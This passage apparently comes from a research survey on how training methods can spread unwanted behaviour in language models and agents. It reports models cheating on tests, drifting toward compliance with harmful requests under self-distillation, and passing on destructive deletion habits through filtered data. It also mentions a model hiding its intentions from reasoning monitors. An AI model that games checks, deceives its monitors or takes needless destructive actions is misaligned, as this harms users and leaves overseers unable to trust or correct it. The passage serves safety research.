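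The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and used a language-model judge to find any remaining cheats. They also read many of the solutions and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They then deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its own honest solutions.

The model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers trained it on the same solutions but kept the original prompt, it cheated less, so the increase came from changing the prompt between sampling and training.

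The researchers attribute this to the model's reasoning, which was still partly about cheating even though the final answers were honest. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong test but wrote the correct function. Such thoughts were originally a response to the encouragement in the prompt, and training without that encouragement taught the model to have them unprompted.

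To see whether the effect was specific to one model, the researchers trained others on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated often from the start, cheated less. But for every model, training without the encouragement led to more cheating than training with it.

Critics offered other explanations. One is that the filter favoured problems on which cheating is difficult, so the model could talk about cheating but not do it. Sampling ten solutions per problem weakens this objection, because it often produced an honest solution even where cheating was common. Another critic pointed out that deleting a prompt before training is a known way to make a model behave as if the prompt were still there, so some increase is unsurprising, though it is surprising that the effect survived the removal of every cheat.

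A third suggestion is that models have firmer habits about answers than about reasoning. Training on 146 examples would then change the reasoning more, and the answers would change as a result. This would explain why models that already cheated often improved, since they had little left to learn about considering cheating but could still learn to reject it. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help test this, but the researchers did not try it.

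They do not think this mechanism explains cheating by current leading models, but it is relevant to methods that delete a hint before training, such as STaR and *FailForge*. Those hints are meant to help with the task, but filtering for success would not remove their side effects on the reasoning.

Inoculation prompting does the reverse, keeping the permission to cheat in the prompt during training and removing it when the model is in use. In *Countdown-Code*, this nearly eliminated cheating once the permission was gone. In both experiments, the model seems to learn whatever behaviour the training prompt does not already explain.

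### Repeated self-distillation with harmless cues

In self-distillation with privileged information, the teacher's prompt includes information that the student's lacks. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested what happens when this information is unrelated to the task. They chose 20 harmful requests that their models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher saw a request with a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the cue. After every update, the new student also became the new teacher.

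The researchers measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests. With "Excellent" as the cue and answers written by the teacher, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. For Qwen, this took only six passes through the 20 requests. With the same cue but answers written by the student, as in OPSD and SDPO, compliance rose only to between 47% and 57%. Scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so ordinary tests of ability would have missed the change.

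Three controls narrow down the cause:

- With the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.
- Fine-tuning on the initial teacher's 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance.
- Self-distillation with the teacher frozen at the initial model did not increase compliance.

The last control shows that the teacher has to change along with the student. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round adds to the shift. Suppose a model begins an answer to a harmful request with a compliant word 1% of the time, and the cue adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A student that copies a frozen teacher stops at 1.6%. If each student becomes the next teacher and the cue adds 0.5 every round, the rate reaches 60% after ten rounds.

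This explanation is incomplete. Adding either cue to the prompt before training left compliance unchanged or reduced it, so it is unclear why repetition pushed the models towards compliance. The changes were indeed largest in the first few words, where earlier research had found that safety training has most of its effect.

Across six Qwen3 models, the increase in compliance grew steadily with model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion, rose by 64 percentage points. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, which gives self-distillation a larger difference to copy.

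In a more realistic version, a second language model played a friendly user who accepted refusals. Compliance rose to as much as 64% when this user stated a harmless style preference before the teacher answered, and to as much as 55% when the user instead commented on the student's answers. The user had to comment positively whatever the student wrote, so it also praised compliance once the student began to comply.

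The 97% figure comes from the version of the model with the highest compliance on a validation set, after the researchers excluded versions that often produced nonsense. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect. Harmless requests had this effect only when the researchers used answers from an already misaligned model to select the requests whose updates would most favour harmful answers. Compliance then reached 83% for Qwen3 14B. A small share of harmful requests could also be enough. With five harmful and 15 random harmless requests, compliance rose to 72% when the teacher wrote the answers, but fell to 14% when the student did.

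None of these experiments involved agent tasks or a check of the final result. An agent's training set might contain few harmful requests, and a reward for completing tasks might slow the drift or have no effect on it. The failure resembles the collapse in *ReSAIL*, where the student also became its own teacher, so *ReSAIL*'s retention penalty is a natural remedy to test.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

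A trait can also spread through data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing something other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy often named the same one.

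Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt about the animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations. This vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar vector, which also affects its answers about animals. Resetting the student's activations along the direction of this vector removed more than half of the preference.

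An agent trained on filtered outputs could still learn the habit the filter was meant to remove. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when a reversible action would have been enough. The teacher then produced 400 runs on safe tasks, such as listing files. The researchers discarded every run that used a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the original 8-billion-parameter model on the rest.

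They tested the result in a simulated environment where the agent could investigate before acting. For comparison, they trained students on runs by two other teachers, one trained on random harmless tasks and one that always chose reversible actions.

| Agent | Destructive action first (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1 | 5.4 |
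| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The effect is large but unreliable. In a simpler single-turn test, three students trained in the same way chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of cases. Students still nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

The filter itself may have carried information, because it discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's runs but almost none of the other teachers', so the students saw different selections of tasks. In larger models, however, the filter kept most runs and the habit still spread. A language model that checked the remaining runs one at a time found only one problem in 1,200, and removing it did not help. Dang and colleagues could not determine what transmitted the habit.

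This matters for developers who restart from an earlier model in each round to avoid accumulating side effects. The students in this experiment were also fresh copies, trained only on runs that had passed a filter, and they still learned the habit.

### Does transmission depend on the fine-tuning method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, whose "rank" determines how many weights it adds to the model for training. In their experiments, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

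The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without one. A habit that appears only with one prompt would be less dangerous, but it could still appear in use because agents often keep the system prompt they were trained with.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes the inverted U to using the same learning rate for every adapter rank. When each rank was trained at its best learning rate, transmission of the preference was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank rose.

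Transmission does not require LoRA, although its strength clearly depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher a preference through a trained vector instead of a prompt, and students acquired the preference even when training updated all their weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transmission without LoRA, using a 160-million-parameter model and a fine-tuned teacher. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result for agents still needs testing without it.

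Tang and colleagues also found weak transmission between different models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students acquired more of the preference than any control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. The share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points when the two models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order. This slightly weakens one inference from the experiment with 146 honest solutions, whose researchers took the effect on other models as evidence that hidden transmission could not be the whole explanation.

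Transmission is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model, as in self-distillation. It can also occur when the teacher doesn't write the training text. Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary prose while a biased teacher supplied only the probabilities for each next token, and the student still acquired the teacher's preference.

A judge model can pass a preference to a student model even when it gives only a single score per output. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote invented syllables or numbers, a judge with a favourite animal scored them, and the student was trained on those scores with GRPO. The student's preference moved towards the judge's in 17 of 46 valid experiments, though the shifts were small. Test suites have no such preferences, so this risk applies mainly to agents whose final results are graded by a language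 model.

A possible defence is to keep the student close to the original model early in training and relax the constraint later. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced transmission while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. It also reports that the transmitted preferences often rose and then fell during training, so testing only the final model can miss them.

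### The safety case for grading steps

Alongside their results in mathematics, Lightman and colleagues argued that step-level supervision has safety benefits. It directly rewards reasoning that people approve of, rather than using the outcome as a proxy for good behaviour. It should also make the reasoning easier to follow. They warned that, in the worst case, a model trained on an imperfect measure of outcomes learns to exploit the measure and becomes misaligned.

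*Countdown-Code* and *Shallow Beliefs* show versions of this worst case in small experiments. The experiment with honest solutions goes further, because the model learned to cheat even though the grades were accurate. But detailed supervision is not safe in itself. In *Progressive Misalignment*, the teacher in effect graded every token, and the model lost its safe behaviour because no person or independent check verified the grades. The argument for step-level supervision depends on grades that reflect human judgement, which are more expensive to collect.

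Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable may also teach it to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat. Developers would then lose a useful way to notice the cheating. Khalifa and colleagues cite research in which a model under this pressure hid its intentions, and warnings that the ability to monitor written reasoning is fragile. Filtering creates the same pressure, because discarding runs with suspicious reasoning amounts to giving them a reward of zero.

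A developer can instead grade the agent's actions and not its reasoning. In *Countdown-Code*, a program could detect cheating by comparing the files before and after a run, and penalising what it detected reduced cheating without reducing true success. For an agent, a similar check could examine each command. However, ordinary filtered self-training would still train the model to imitate the reasoning in every run that passed. Excluding the reasoning from the loss would prevent this direct imitation, but the experiment with honest solutions did not try it, although the result would have been most informative there.
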